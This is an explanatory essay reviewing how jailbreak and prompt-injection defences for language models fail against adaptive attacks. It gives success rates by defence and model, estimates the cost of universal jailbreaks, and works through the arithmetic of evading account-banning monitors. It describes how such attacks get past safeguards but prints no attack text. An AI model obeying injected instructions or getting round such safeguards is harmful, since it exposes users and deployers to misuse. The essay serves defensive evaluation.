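The attacks in a fixed collection worked on other systems, usually before the defence existed, and none was chosen to defeat it. The *Purple Problem* study shows how much this matters. Its task is to stop a model from writing the word "purple", which leaves little room for errors in judging whether an attack worked. A standing instruction not to write the word stopped 86.3% of attack strings prepared without that instruction, but almost none of those prepared with it in place.

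Adapting the attack may not take much work. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) describes how two researchers reached 100% success against Circuit Breakers, a training-based defence, by making three changes to the attack used in its original evaluation. (That attack needed access to the model's internals.)

### The Attacker Moves Second

The broadest test of adaptive attacks appeared in October 2025. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, examined 12 defences, most of which had originally reported near-zero attack success rates. Some were designed to stop jailbreaks and others to stop prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads, such as an email. They fall into four groups:

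- prompting, which adds instructions or marks trusted text (Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO)
- training on attacks (Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign)
- filter models that look for attacks (Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard, Model Armor)
- checks that rely on something the attacker doesn't know (Data Sentinel, MELON)

Nasr and colleagues attacked each defence with programs or people that revised their inputs in response to the defended system's behaviour. These attacks succeeded 98% of the time against RPO and 100% against Circuit Breakers. Against MetaSecAlign they succeeded 96% of the time, compared with the 2% reported earlier. Data Sentinel had reportedly missed almost no attacks, but these bypassed it in every case.

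The next table shows results on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office and travel tasks for AI agents. The search could make up to 800 queries in each of 80 scenarios. All columns except the last are for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the median query count includes only successful attacks.

| Defence | Ordinary tasks completed | Fixed attack | Adaptive search | Median queries | Adaptive search on GPT-5 Mini |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
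| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 13 | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 75% | 28% | 99% | 14 | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 73% | 21% | 95% | 14 | 69% |
| PromptGuard | 72% | 26% | 94% | 21 | 75% |
| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% | 22 | 56% |
| MELON | 58% | 0% | 89% | 20 | 71% |
| Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% | 30 | 81% |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 46 | 49% |

PIGuard offered the most protection on Gemini, but it nearly halved the number of ordinary tasks the agent completed. On GPT-5 Mini, the fixed attack never succeeded, even without a defence, so testing with it could not show whether any of the defences helped on that model.

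The GPT-5 Mini results also show that Nasr and colleagues slightly overstate their case when they write that prompting defences are no more robust than an undefended model. Spotlighting lowered the attack success rate from 75% to 47% without reducing the number of completed tasks. With 80 scenarios, this drop is unlikely to be due to chance alone, although Nasr and colleagues note that results vary a lot between runs and expect a larger budget to raise the rates.

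In the tests of filter models, the search also received the detector's confidence score, which commercial services may not reveal. However, people succeeded with less feedback. In a competition with over 500 participants, at least one person succeeded in each of 29 scenarios, while the search succeeded in 69% of them. This comparison favours the participants as a group because they made many independent attempts. Three participants tried all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two were less successful than the search.

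Nasr and colleagues left out systems in which the agent plans its actions before it reads any outside material, because hidden instructions can't change the plan in most of their scenarios. Such systems can do fewer kinds of tasks. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) tested another defence that works outside the model, and the attack success rate stayed low, at 4.2% before the attack was adapted and 2.6% after. These results are preliminary and come from a very small test, and the adaptive attack may have been weak, since it succeeded less often than the fixed one.

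### Frontier models in 2026

Developers have made old attacks much less effective. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) tested three Anthropic models with 7,826 harmful requests. An attack counted as successful only if at least four of five judge models classified the reply as harmful.

| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
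| Fixed disguises, such as encodings | 0.17% | 0.04% | not tested |
| One persuasive rewording, without feedback | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Adaptive tree search | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |

The first row makes the gap look larger than it is, because each request appears in it six times, once for each disguise, while the tree search result includes each request only once, after several tries. On Opus 4.8, the 80 successes with fixed disguises could cover at most 1.0% of the requests. The search still succeeded on more than eight times as many requests.

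Fable 5 returned no answer to 44% of the attempts in the last two rows. Among the attempts that got an answer, the tree search succeeded about equally often against Opus 4.8 (10.1%) and Fable 5 (9.7%), and somewhat more often against Fable 5.1 (12.1%). Franco used a different attacking model for Fable 5.1, so the comparison doesn't establish that Fable 5.1 is less robust. The study used only harmful requests, so it doesn't measure false alarms. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that combines refusals under attack with answers to harmless requests.

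OpenAI reports in *Path to Astra* (September 2026) that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But the GPT-6.2 system card, quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), reports regressions in jailbreak resistance, after which OpenAI adjusted what the models refuse.

Independent testers also find large differences between models. In November 2026, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* put the chance that a single attempt breaks a model's safeguards against chemical misuse at 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon. In prompt injection tests with 15 attacks, the rates ranged from 2.3% for Gemini 4 Argon to 94.3% for an open Nvidia model, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*.

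The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) says it has broken the safeguards of every model it has tested, although some now take more time, effort and expertise to break. It has also developed an automated black-box attack that works against the most robust deployed defences.

### Is a higher cost to the attacker enough?

Developers can argue that a defence is good enough if breaking it is sufficiently expensive. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, the research nonprofit FAR.AI (2026) estimated the cost of finding a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. An attack on Grok 4.5 that worked across all the domains tested cost $58. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that one would cost more than $14,000.

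These estimates depend on the judge. The technical report *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) states that the judge missed 24.7% of harmful replies from Gemini 3.1 Pro. If the misses are random, an attack that works on 90% of requests would appear to work on about 68% and would not count as universal. The true cost for that model may therefore be lower than reported.

A cost of $14,000 would deter most casual users but not a well-funded group. Spread over 1,000 requests, it is $14 each, and anyone who copies the finished jailbreak pays nothing. An attacker can also choose whichever sufficiently capable model is cheapest to jailbreak, so a developer whose defence is expensive to break mainly prevents misuse that needs its particular model.

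Many of the defences that Nasr and colleagues tested add only a trivial cost for the attacker. PIGuard raised the median number of queries from 13 to 46, which adds 33 cents at an assumed price of one cent per query.

The number of queries matters more when each one risks detection. If a monitor has a 1% chance of banning an attacker at each query, the attacker's chance of avoiding a ban is 88% over 13 queries, 63% over 46, and only 0.03% over 800. But if a replacement account costs $5 and the attacker can continue the search from there, 800 queries lead to about eight bans and add only $40. Monitoring protects much better if new accounts are hard to get, or if the monitor recognises the same search on a new account. OpenAI says that Astra's safeguards handle context across conversations better and that the company applies stricter rules to higher-risk accounts.

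The defender's costs are high too, because a developer has to look for every weakness it can find, while an attacker needs only one. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 reports more than 700,000 GPU hours of automated searching for universal jailbreaks. At an assumed $1 per hour, that is $700,000, or 50 times FAR.AI's minimum estimate for breaking GPT-5.6 Sol.
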